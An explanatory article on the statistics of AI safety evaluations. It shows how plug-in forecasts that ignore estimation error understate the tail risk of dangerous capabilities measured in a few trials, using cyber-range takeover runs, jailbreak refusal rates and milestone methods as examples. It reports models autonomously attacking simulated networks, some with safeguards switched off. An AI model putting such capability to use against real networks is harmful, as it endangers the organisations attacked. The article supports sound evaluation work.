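# Do predictive intervals that ignore estimation error understate AI risk measured in a few trials?

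## What is a predictive interval, and what is left out when estimation error is ignored?

A predictive interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. A weather forecaster might say that tomorrow's high will fall between 11 and 16 degrees with probability 90%. The forecaster gets this range by fitting a statistical model to past data and working out what it implies for the next case. Because the data are finite, the fit is never exactly right. Statisticians call the gap between a fitted quantity and its true value estimation error, and weather forecasters call it parameter uncertainty. Treating the fitted values as the true ones ignores this error and usually makes the interval too narrow.

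The same problem comes up when evaluators test how often an AI model does something dangerous. They give the model a number of attempts, or trials, and score each one as a success if it manages to do the dangerous thing and a failure if it doesn't. Trials can be expensive, so there are often few. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

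Suppose someone then asks how many of the next ten attempts will succeed. The natural guess is three. It is harder to say how far off that guess might be, and the answer has two parts.

### Two sources of doubt

Even if the model's true success rate were exactly 30%, the next ten trials would not always produce three successes. The count would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, so one or five successes would not be unusual. This variation is outcome noise, and more testing beforehand would not remove it.

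But 30% is only an estimate from ten trials, and its difference from the model's true rate is the estimation error. A model with a true rate of 15% gets three or more successes in ten trials about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% gets three or fewer about 17% of the time. Three successes in ten trials is quite compatible with either rate, but the two rates would lead to very different forecasts.

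Engineers who predict equipment failures make the same distinction. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes prediction uncertainty as a combination of process variability and parameter uncertainty. In one of its examples, inspectors had found cracks in eight of 20,000 steam generator tubes in nuclear power plants over three years, and the forecast had to cover the next seven years. With only eight events, parameter uncertainty is a large part of the prediction uncertainty.

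A standard identity, the law of total variance, adds the two parts up. Let p be the unknown success rate, m the number of future trials and Y the number of them that succeed. Then

Var(Y | data) = E[m p(1 − p) | data] + m² Var(p | data).

The first term is outcome noise, which is the binomial variance for a given rate, averaged over the rates that are plausible given the data. The second term is estimation error. The expected count for a given rate p is mp, so uncertainty about p makes the expected count uncertain too. Because variance uses squared deviations, the variance of mp is m² times the variance of p.

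Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, give a version for a forecaster who simply estimates p by the observed fraction of successes in n past trials. The variance of the forecast's error is then (n + m)(m/n) p(1 − p), which multiplies out to

m p(1 − p) + (m²/n) p(1 − p).

With ten past trials, ten future ones and a success rate of 0.3, each term of the variance is 2.1, so estimation error makes up half of the variance. Leaving it out shrinks the standard deviation of the forecast from about 2.0 successes to about 1.4.

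The variance from outcome noise grows in proportion to m, the number of future trials, while the variance from estimation error grows in proportion to m². Over many trials, good and bad luck mostly cancel, but an error in the estimated rate shifts the expected count in the same direction in every trial. If the evaluator uses the same ten trials to forecast the next hundred, outcome noise contributes 21 to the variance and estimation error contributes 210.

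### Intervals for the rate and intervals for outcomes

Reports of AI evaluations, if they give error bars at all, usually give them for the rate. These error bars can be confidence intervals or credible intervals, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often mistake one for the other. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with probability 95%, given the data and a prior, which is a starting distribution for the rate. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson score interval, a confidence interval that works well in small samples, runs from about 11% to 60%.

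A credible interval needs that prior, and for success rates the convenient choice is a Beta distribution. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b, which act like counts of successes and failures. Its mean is a/(a + b). After x successes in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no particular view about the rate, is Beta(½, ½), which acts like half a success and half a failure seen in advance. After three successes in ten trials, it becomes Beta(3.5, 7.5), with a mean of 32% and a 95% credible interval from about 9% to 61%. Bowyer and colleagues start instead from a uniform prior, which adds one success and one failure to the counts and gives a mean of 33%.

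A predictive interval is a range for something that can be observed, such as the number of successes in the next ten trials. Neither kind of interval for the rate is a forecast, because the rate itself is never observed. Reading "9% to 61%" as "between one and six of the next ten" leaves out the outcome noise. Even an evaluator who knew the rate exactly would still need a range for the count.

A plug-in forecast instead leaves out uncertainty about the rate. It treats the fitted rate, here 30%, as the true rate and computes the distribution of future outcomes from it. That distribution puts 92% of its probability on one to five successes, and allowing for doubt about the rate spreads it out in both directions. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast the plug-in approach with the Bayesian one, in which the forecaster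 computes a forecast for every possible rate and averages them, weighting each by how plausible that rate is given the data. This average is the predictive distribution. If the rate has a Beta distribution, the predictive distribution is beta-binomial.

We judge any of these intervals by its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains its target. The target is the true rate for a confidence interval and the future outcome for a predictive interval. Coverage is often lower than the stated level. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 100 questions each, the textbook 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

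A plug-in interval for a success count is only as wide as outcome noise alone would justify, but by the variance formula, the actual errors are larger by a factor of √(1 + m/n). If both samples are large enough for the normal approximation to hold, a nominal 90% interval performs as follows.

| Future trials compared with past trials | Share of variance from estimation error | Actual coverage of a 90% plug-in interval |
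|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 9% | 88% |
| Equally many | 50% | 76% |
| Ten times as many | 91% | 38% |

These figures are only rough for ten trials, but they show that coverage depends much more on the ratio of future to past trials than on the absolute number. An evaluator with a thousand trials who forecasts the next thousand has the same 76% coverage as one with a hundred who forecasts the next hundred. In their review of methods, Tian and colleagues leave plug-in prediction off their list for binomial counts because it works only when the future trials are few relative to the past ones. It also breaks down completely when the model fails every trial, because the fitted rate is then zero and the forecast rules out any success.

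Coverage is an average over all the data sets an evaluator might have collected. In their work on future failures, Tian and colleagues distinguish it from conditional coverage, the probability that an interval is right given the data actually collected. Conditional coverage can be much higher or lower than the average. If a model with a true success rate of 50% happens to succeed in only three of ten trials, the forecast will be too low, even if the method has perfect average coverage. Perfect average coverage only ensures that such cases are as rare, over many evaluations, as the stated probability implies.

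### Exchangeability

All of this assumes that the next ten trials are like the last ten. The formal version of that assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the trials carries no information. A forecaster therefore gives every arrangement of three successes and seven failures the same probability. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with draws from an urn that holds balls of two colours in unknown proportion. The observer learns about the urn's contents from how many balls of each colour are drawn, regardless of their order.

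Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If the forecaster treated the draws as independent, with a known chance of white on each, the first ten would provide no information about the eleventh, and running trials would be pointless. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability is a judgement about the forecaster's information, not a physical property of the urn.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of successes and failures is exchangeable however far one extends it, its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a single rate from a prior and then run independent trials at that rate. In the long run, the observed frequency of successes converges to that rate. Judging the trials exchangeable therefore justifies using one p for both past and future trials, as both variance formulas do. Without exchangeability, the rate that produced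 the data may differ from the rate in the forecast, and neither formula measures the difference. Every calculation in the following sections assumes exchangeability, including those that handle estimation error correctly.

Exchangeability is easy to violate. If an evaluator improves the prompt after each failed attempt, the order of the trials matters. The ten attempts on The Last Ones are plausibly exchangeable with an eleventh attempt by the same model, with the same tools, on the same network. This is less plausible for an attempt on a real company's network or by next month's release of the model.

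### Why weather forecasters ran into the problem

An ensemble forecast is a set of runs of a weather model that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model's physics. Forecasters use the spread of the runs to measure how uncertain the weather is, but the raw spread is often wrong. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, examined wind-speed forecasts for more than 9,000 stations from the two 50-run ensembles of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one physics-based and one AI-based, and found that both were much too narrow. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, writes that both systems often show systematic errors. Weather services therefore apply ensemble post-processing, in which they fit a statistical relation between past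 forecasts and the observations that followed, then use it to correct today's forecast. In the simplest case the relation is a straight line, and its slope and intercept are fitted parameters with their own estimation error.

That error matters mainly because the records tend to be short. When a weather service upgrades its model, the errors that the correction has to remove change, so the old forecasts become much less useful. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) explains that rerunning the new model on past dates solves this but takes a lot of computing. Many services instead use a sliding window of recent cases. ECMWF put its AI ensemble into operation on 1 July 2025 and replaced it with a second version on 12 May 2026, so the first version's record covers less than a year. Kocsis and Baran fitted their corrections to 60 days at a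 time; when they tried 30 days, the fits became unstable for forecasts more than ten days ahead. Forecasts of a whole season or year have even fewer cases to learn from, since each year adds only one.

Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, observed that forecasters commonly treated fitted parameters as known constants. They measured the effect on forecasts of annual mean temperature, with corrections fitted to 25 years of data. The 90% intervals that ignored estimation error contained the observed temperature 81% of the time, compared with 89% for intervals that allowed for it.

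### Three meanings of "risk"

People use "risk" to mean at least three quantities, and whether ignoring estimation error understates the risk from an AI model depends on which one they mean.

One quantity is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An evaluator reports this chance as, for example, 30%, and it is the right number for a user who will make one request.

Another is the chance of at least one success in many attempts, which matters when an attacker can retry freely and needs to succeed only once. For a known success rate p and N independent attempts, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 1% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

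The last is a high quantile of the number of successes, such as the count that the future total has a 95% probability of staying at or below. Tian and colleagues call this an upper prediction bound in the review of methods. It is the natural quantity for a company deciding how many incidents its response team should be able to handle in a month. In the example of 3 in 10, the plug-in value for the next ten attempts is five.

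Ignoring estimation error affects these three quantities differently. The same plug-in forecast can understate the high quantile, get the chance of success on a single attempt about right, and overstate the chance of at least one success.

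## How do safety evaluations turn a few trials into a reported probability?

Whichever meaning of risk evaluators have in mind, they start from a short record of successes and failures. They publish that record in several forms. Some let a reader work out a forecast, while others omit the number of trials and leave very little basis for one.

### Ten runs on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes ranges in which experts have arranged weaknesses into a chain that begins just after an attacker gains access. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. Nobody defends the network and there is no penalty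 for setting off alarms, so even a perfect estimate of the success rate would describe success against an undefended target.

AISI allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most models get ten such runs, but AISI gave some older ones, including Claude Opus 4.5, 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five up to 100 million. Narrowing a confidence interval is expensive because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

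OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, after Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10. A difference of one success means very little. Two models with the same true success rate of 25% would get different counts in ten runs each about four times in five.

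AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. The average uses more of the data than a yes-or-no score does, but it is hard to convert into a chance of completion. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, so it must have averaged about 18 in the other seven. A model that got stuck after step 22 every time would have the same average but would never complete the range.

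### The shaded band on the chart

AISI plots average progress against the number of tokens used and shades the area between the worst run and the best. AISI attaches no probability to this band, although it looks like an error bar. Nor is it a confidence interval for the average, because adding runs usually narrows a confidence interval but can only widen this band or leave it unchanged.

The band from the worst run to the best is not a predictive interval either, but a reader can turn it into one. If the next run is exchangeable with the n runs on the chart, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1. It falls outside the band only if it is the new best or the new worst, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). At a given token budget, a band from ten runs therefore contains the next run with a probability of at least 9/11, or 82%. This minimum is 88% for 15 runs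 and 67% for five.

This calculation has no fitted parameters, so there is no estimation error to ignore. But it shows that for models with 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that, the chart's band is likely to narrow after 10 million tokens, where it also becomes less reliable. A reader could easily mistake the narrowing for greater certainty.

To estimate the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, AISI draws 1,000 resamples of its tasks and runs, then shades the central 50% and 95% of the resulting estimates. These bands are intervals for the fitted task length and don't predict the outcome of the next attempt.

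### What lies behind "every completed run"

In December 2026, AISI reported results from a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it "in every completed run", while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

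The word "completed" excludes a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Excluding it is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with how the run was going. If faults were more common in long runs that were heading for failure, excluding the interrupted runs would inflate the success rate.

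Adding 95% Wilson intervals to AISI's counts shows how much doubt about the rate remains.

| Model and range | Completed | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| The same, counting the interrupted run as a failure | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% |
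| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

After 12 successes in 12 runs, a plug-in forecast gives failure a probability of zero, but a model that fails one run in ten would still succeed 12 times in a row 28% of the time. The difference between these failure rates hardly matters when the question is whether the model can do the task at all, because a single success is enough to show that it can.

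Time before release may well limit the number of runs more than money does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November.

The set-up also adds uncertainty that an interval computed from the counts cannot reflect, because another 12 runs would repeat the same conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. All three made the task easier than attacking a defended company through a public product. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

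### Percentages with and without a count

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, observes in *When Success Rates Mislead* that these cards typically use success rates as the main measure and contain little or no analysis of cost. Success rates are easy to compare between models, but readers cannot tell from a percentage alone how many trials produced it.

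OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 91.5% could come from 183 refusals in 200 requests, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points, or from 1,830 in 2,000, with a margin of just over one. The average also doesn't show whether a few requests always get through or all of them get through occasionally. Retrying helps an attacker much more in the second case.

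Some evaluators add a plus-or-minus figure, which could be the standard deviation of individual results, the standard error of their average, or half the width of a confidence interval. The figure helps only if readers know which of these it is. METR (2025), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, labels its figure clearly, reporting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average success rate of 38% (±19%, 95% CI) on a set of software issues. The confidence interval therefore runs from 19% to 57%. If 19 points had been the standard error, the 95% interval would have been about twice as wide.

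METR's interval is about as wide as 25 independent trials would give. A forecast of the success rate in 25 more trials would also have to include outcome noise, which multiplies the margin by √2, to about 27 points. Neither margin accounts for scoring errors. METR's 38% came from automated tests, and when its staff reviewed a subset of the solutions by hand, they found none that a project could accept without changes.

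### "Solved at least once"

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, but that its average success rate on those scenarios was 59%. A scenario that the model solves in only one of many attempts counts fully towards the 9 but barely raises the average. The model also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once.

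The share of tasks solved at least once also depends on the number of attempts. A task with a 10% success rate per attempt has a 41% chance of being solved within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. If a task was solved at least once, a reader can infer that future success is possible, but not how likely it is. Two models are comparable on this measure only if both had the same number of attempts.

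Researchers avoid this ambiguity by stating the number of attempts, k, and reporting the chance of success within k attempts, known as pass@k. With c successes in n trials of one task, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Three successes in ten trials give an estimate of 92% for five attempts. For eight attempts the estimate is already 100%, because only seven trials failed and any group of eight must include a success. That certainty is an artefact of having ten trials. Beyond ten attempts the formula has no value at all, and a forecaster needs a model of how success rates vary. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) uses the beta-binomial distribution for this purpose.

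### When no attempt succeeds

A report of no successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 43% after five attempts with no successes, 24% after 12, and 4% after 100. Even a model with a 24% success rate per attempt would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 12 attempts.

The limits also apply only to attempts under the same conditions. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, but a newer checkpoint of the same model later completed it.

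Sometimes a developer reports a judgement instead of a rate. A model can reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework by, for example, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. During early testing of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level of capability. The statement gives no forecast, but it is a sensible description of a small sample, since a few failures cannot show that an ability is absent. By November OpenAI had more evidence and rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

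### Multiplying success rates step by step

If a model never completes a long task, evaluators can still learn something by testing it in parts. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for this purpose. They divided a task into milestones and started the model at each one from a prepared state, as if it had just completed everything before. Then they measured how often it got through the next part. If the only way to finish is to pass milestones M₁ to Mₙ in order, the chance of completing the task is

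P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Suppose a task has two halves, and the model passes each with probability 10%, for an overall success rate of 1%. A hundred full runs would produce no successes 37% of the time, and the standard deviation of the estimated rate would be about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Running a hundred trials of each half and multiplying the two pass rates cuts the standard deviation to about 0.43 points. The total work need not be much greater, since each trial covers only half of the task.

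The method can also produce very small upper bounds from few trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of the original results, for a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% credibility. If the 40 failures had been attempts at the whole task, a similar calculation would have given a bound of about 9%. Almost all of the difference comes from the assumption that the model must pass four separate milestones in sequence.

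*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and the models were GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and collected 100 samples per milestone. They checked whether the milestone method's 97.5% interval contained the rate measured in the full runs.

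The interval contained the measured rate for nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in the prescribed order. When any run with the right final answer counted, the interval missed the measured rate for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Models could reach the answer by other routes, such as doing the steps in a different order, and the formula gives those routes no probability.

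The rates from the full runs also have sampling error, so chance could easily explain one miss, but seven are far too many. The intervals did allow for estimation error. They failed because the product of the milestone rates differed from the full-run rate, and more trials would only have narrowed them around the wrong value. Højmark and colleagues had also picked highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method, and they expect the bias to be worse in complex real-world work such as debugging a large codebase.

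They found a more serious fault in another method from the same Google DeepMind work, which brings in a human expert when the model cannot pass a milestone. At each step, the expert goes through the model's candidate actions in order of the probability the model assigns them, most probable first, and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that action has rank i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the top-ranked action halves the estimate. A model that always completes a ten-step task unaided would therefore get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

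Even a correct bound for one trial would not tell us what happens over many attempts, which depends on how much progress a failed attempt destroys. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the 40 failures on "Implement paper" to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones a model could make before the bound on its chance of finishing the task rose above 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They got 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps each milestone it has passed.

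Both numbers depend on the assumption that success rates measured from prepared states are upper limits for the rates in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. The trials do not test this assumption, and it can fail when attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 10% of deployments some feature of the environment lets the model pass both milestones of a task, and in the other 90% it can pass neither. Trials in fresh environments would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying these rates would give 1%, but the true chance of completing the task is 10%.

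## How far does the forecast change when success counts are treated as uncertain?

To turn a success count into a forecast, the evaluator chooses a beta prior for the success rate and a number of future trials. The forecast is then a beta-binomial distribution, which the evaluator can compute in a spreadsheet. How far it departs from the plug-in forecast depends mainly on how few successes there were and how many future trials it covers.

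### Averaging over the possible rates

Starting from a Beta(a, b) prior, x successes in n trials give the rate p a Beta(c, d) distribution, where c = a + x and d = b + n − x. Its density is

p^(c−1) (1 − p)^(d−1) / B(c, d).

Here B(c, d) is the beta function, the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1. Dividing by it makes the total probability 1. For a known rate p, the chance of y successes in the next m trials is binomial:

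C(m, y) p^y (1 − p)^(m−y).

Since nobody knows p, the forecaster multiplies the two expressions and integrates over every possible rate. The powers of p combine, and so do the powers of 1 − p, which leaves another beta function:

P(Y = y | data) = C(m, y) B(c + y, d + m − y) / B(c, d).

There is also a way to get these probabilities without integrals. The chance that the next trial succeeds is c/(c + d). If it succeeds, add one to c, and if it fails, add one to d, then repeat for the trial after that. With 3 successes in 10 trials and the Jeffreys prior, c is 3.5 and d is 7.5, so the chance that all of the next ten trials fail is

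7.5/11 × 8.5/12 × … × 16.5/20 = 6.8%.

The plug-in forecast multiplies ten factors of 0.7 and gets 2.8%. The factors in the beta-binomial product rise from 0.68 to 0.83 because each further failure is evidence that the success rate is low. Further successes are likewise evidence of a high rate, so very high and very low counts are both more likely than the plug-in forecast implies.

| Successes in the next ten trials | Plug-in binomial | Beta-binomial (Jeffreys) |
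|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 or 2 | 35.5% | 33.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 57.0% | 46.9% |
| 6 or 7 | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 or more | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The chance of six or more successes is 4.7% under the plug-in forecast and 12.9% under the beta-binomial. The 95% upper bound on the count rises from five to seven, because the beta-binomial gives a 94.2% chance of six or fewer, just short of 95%. The relative gap widens at higher counts, and eight or more successes are about 13 times as likely under the beta-binomial as under the plug-in forecast.

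The expected number of successes rises only from 3.0 to 3.2, so ignoring estimation error here makes little difference to someone who reports only that number.

### Ten failures out of ten

After ten trials with no successes, the plug-in forecast assigns zero probability to any future success. The chance of at least three successes in the next ten trials is 3.9% with the Jeffreys prior and 9.0% with a uniform prior. Both probabilities are small, but a safety evaluator would usually want to distinguish them from zero. The data provide little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

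One can avoid a prior by asking which rates would make the result surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is 25.9% after ten failures and 2.95% after 100. When the number of trials, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 30% for ten trials, which is a little too high, and 3% for 100, which is close enough for practical purposes.

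Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a serious complication in their own operations. Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. This happens because a small trial gives a high limit however rare the effect is.

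The rule of three bounds the event rate, but people sometimes mistakenly apply it to the number of events in the next sample. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the idea that after n trials with no events, three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in the next n. Three is a limit on the expected number, so it doesn't account for random variation in the count itself. With a uniform prior and two large samples of equal size, the first with no events, the chance of k or more events in the second is about (½)^k. The probability of three or fewer is therefore 93.75%, just short of 95%, and Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts. The Jeffreys prior would give a bound of only two. They favour the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three.

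Using the upper limit in place of the estimate also gives a poor forecast. An evaluator who saw ten failures and assumed a success rate of 25.9% would put the chance of three or more successes in the next ten trials at 50%, far above the 3.9% or 9.0% from the full calculation. The forecast is so high because the evaluator has treated a deliberately pessimistic rate as certain.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a case in which this kind of caution understates the risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit as the rate gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average rate under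 their prior gives 5.3%, almost three times as much. The limit gives the lower figure because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

### From 50 trials to 1,000

The gap is much larger when a small test is used to forecast incidents in wide use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of 50 trials, and a company wants to forecast the number of incidents in 1,000 similar attempts. The plug-in forecast is binomial with a rate of 2%. Its mean is 20 and its 95% upper bound is 28, though the probability of 27 or fewer incidents is already 94.9%.

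With the Jeffreys prior, the rate has a Beta(1.5, 49.5) distribution after the test, and the 95% upper bound on the count is 77. Estimation error makes up 95% of the forecast's variance. A company that prepared for 28 incidents would think it had a 3% chance of seeing more, but the beta-binomial chance is about 41%.

Some of this difference comes from the prior. The Jeffreys prior adds half a success to the one observed in the test, which raises the expected count from 20 to 29. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no successes or failures, so it keeps the expected count at 20. With that prior, the upper bound is 60 and the chance of more than 28 incidents is about 25%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the upper bound from 28 to 60, and the Jeffreys prior raises it further to 77.

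### How much the prior matters

The same comparison is possible for all three examples.

| Evidence and forecast | Plug-in | Haldane | Jeffreys | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10: chance of 6 or more in the next 10 | 4.7% | 11.5% | 12.9% | 14.2% |
| 0 in 10: chance of 3 or more in the next 10 | 0% | 0% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 50: 95% upper bound for the next 1,000 | 28 | 60 | 77 | 91 |

After three successes in ten trials, the choice among these priors matters much less than the decision to use one, but after no successes the choice matters a great deal. The Haldane prior is useless after no successes because it leaves all the probability on a rate of zero and reproduces the plug-in forecast. The example with 50 trials is more sensitive to the prior than the one with three successes in ten, so the number of trials is a poor guide to whether the prior will matter, and the number of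 successes is a better one for rare events.

Winkler and colleagues examine the case of zero successes using Beta(a, a) priors, with a ranging from just above 0 to 1. After ten failures, the 95% upper limit for the rate ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on a. They conclude that no prior is uninformative here and that forecasters should use what they know. Beta(a, a) priors are symmetric, so before any trials they give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is absurd for most rare harms.

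Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior centred on the old risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate of the risk is 0.022%.

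That sevenfold fall seems far too large. Even if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the result is weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The fall comes from the shape of the prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), which already places most of its probability on risks very close to zero. An informative prior can give odd results even when its mean and upper limit are sensible.

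Bowyer and colleagues are more sceptical of informative priors. They accept that prior knowledge can tighten an interval, but say that forecasters usually lack reliable knowledge of what the right prior is. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an example that supports this worry, though they intended it to show the benefit of priors. In their simulation, resampling the test questions failed to show that one model was better than another, while a Bayesian analysis reached the correct conclusion. But the prior already favoured the better model and had the weight of about 4,000 questions on a task with only 200, so it largely determined the result.

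*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether past results make good priors for new AI tests. It predicted whether AI systems would pass benchmark items from at most 31 observed outcomes. Across 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, a prior mean taken from 17.7 million public responses and given the weight of two observations did no better on average than a prior mean of 50%. Giving the public data the weight of 32 observations made the forecasts worse.

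After 31 outcomes, changing the mean of a prior with a weight of two from 10% to 90% moves the prediction by less than five percentage points. That is little for a benchmark score near 50%, but if all 31 trials failed, the same change would raise the estimated rate ninefold, from 0.6% to 5.5%. For rare dangerous behaviour, it would be sensible to report the forecast under both the Jeffreys and the uniform prior. If the two lead to different decisions, the evaluator needs more trials.

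### Do the standard intervals contain the true rate?

Intervals calculated from a prior are useful only if they contain the values they are meant to contain. Bowyer and colleagues tested this for intervals for the success rate, using simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They computed several kinds of interval for each data set and repeated the whole simulation five times.

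The textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to see how much the estimate varies, also did badly in small samples. Coverage for Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level at every sample size.

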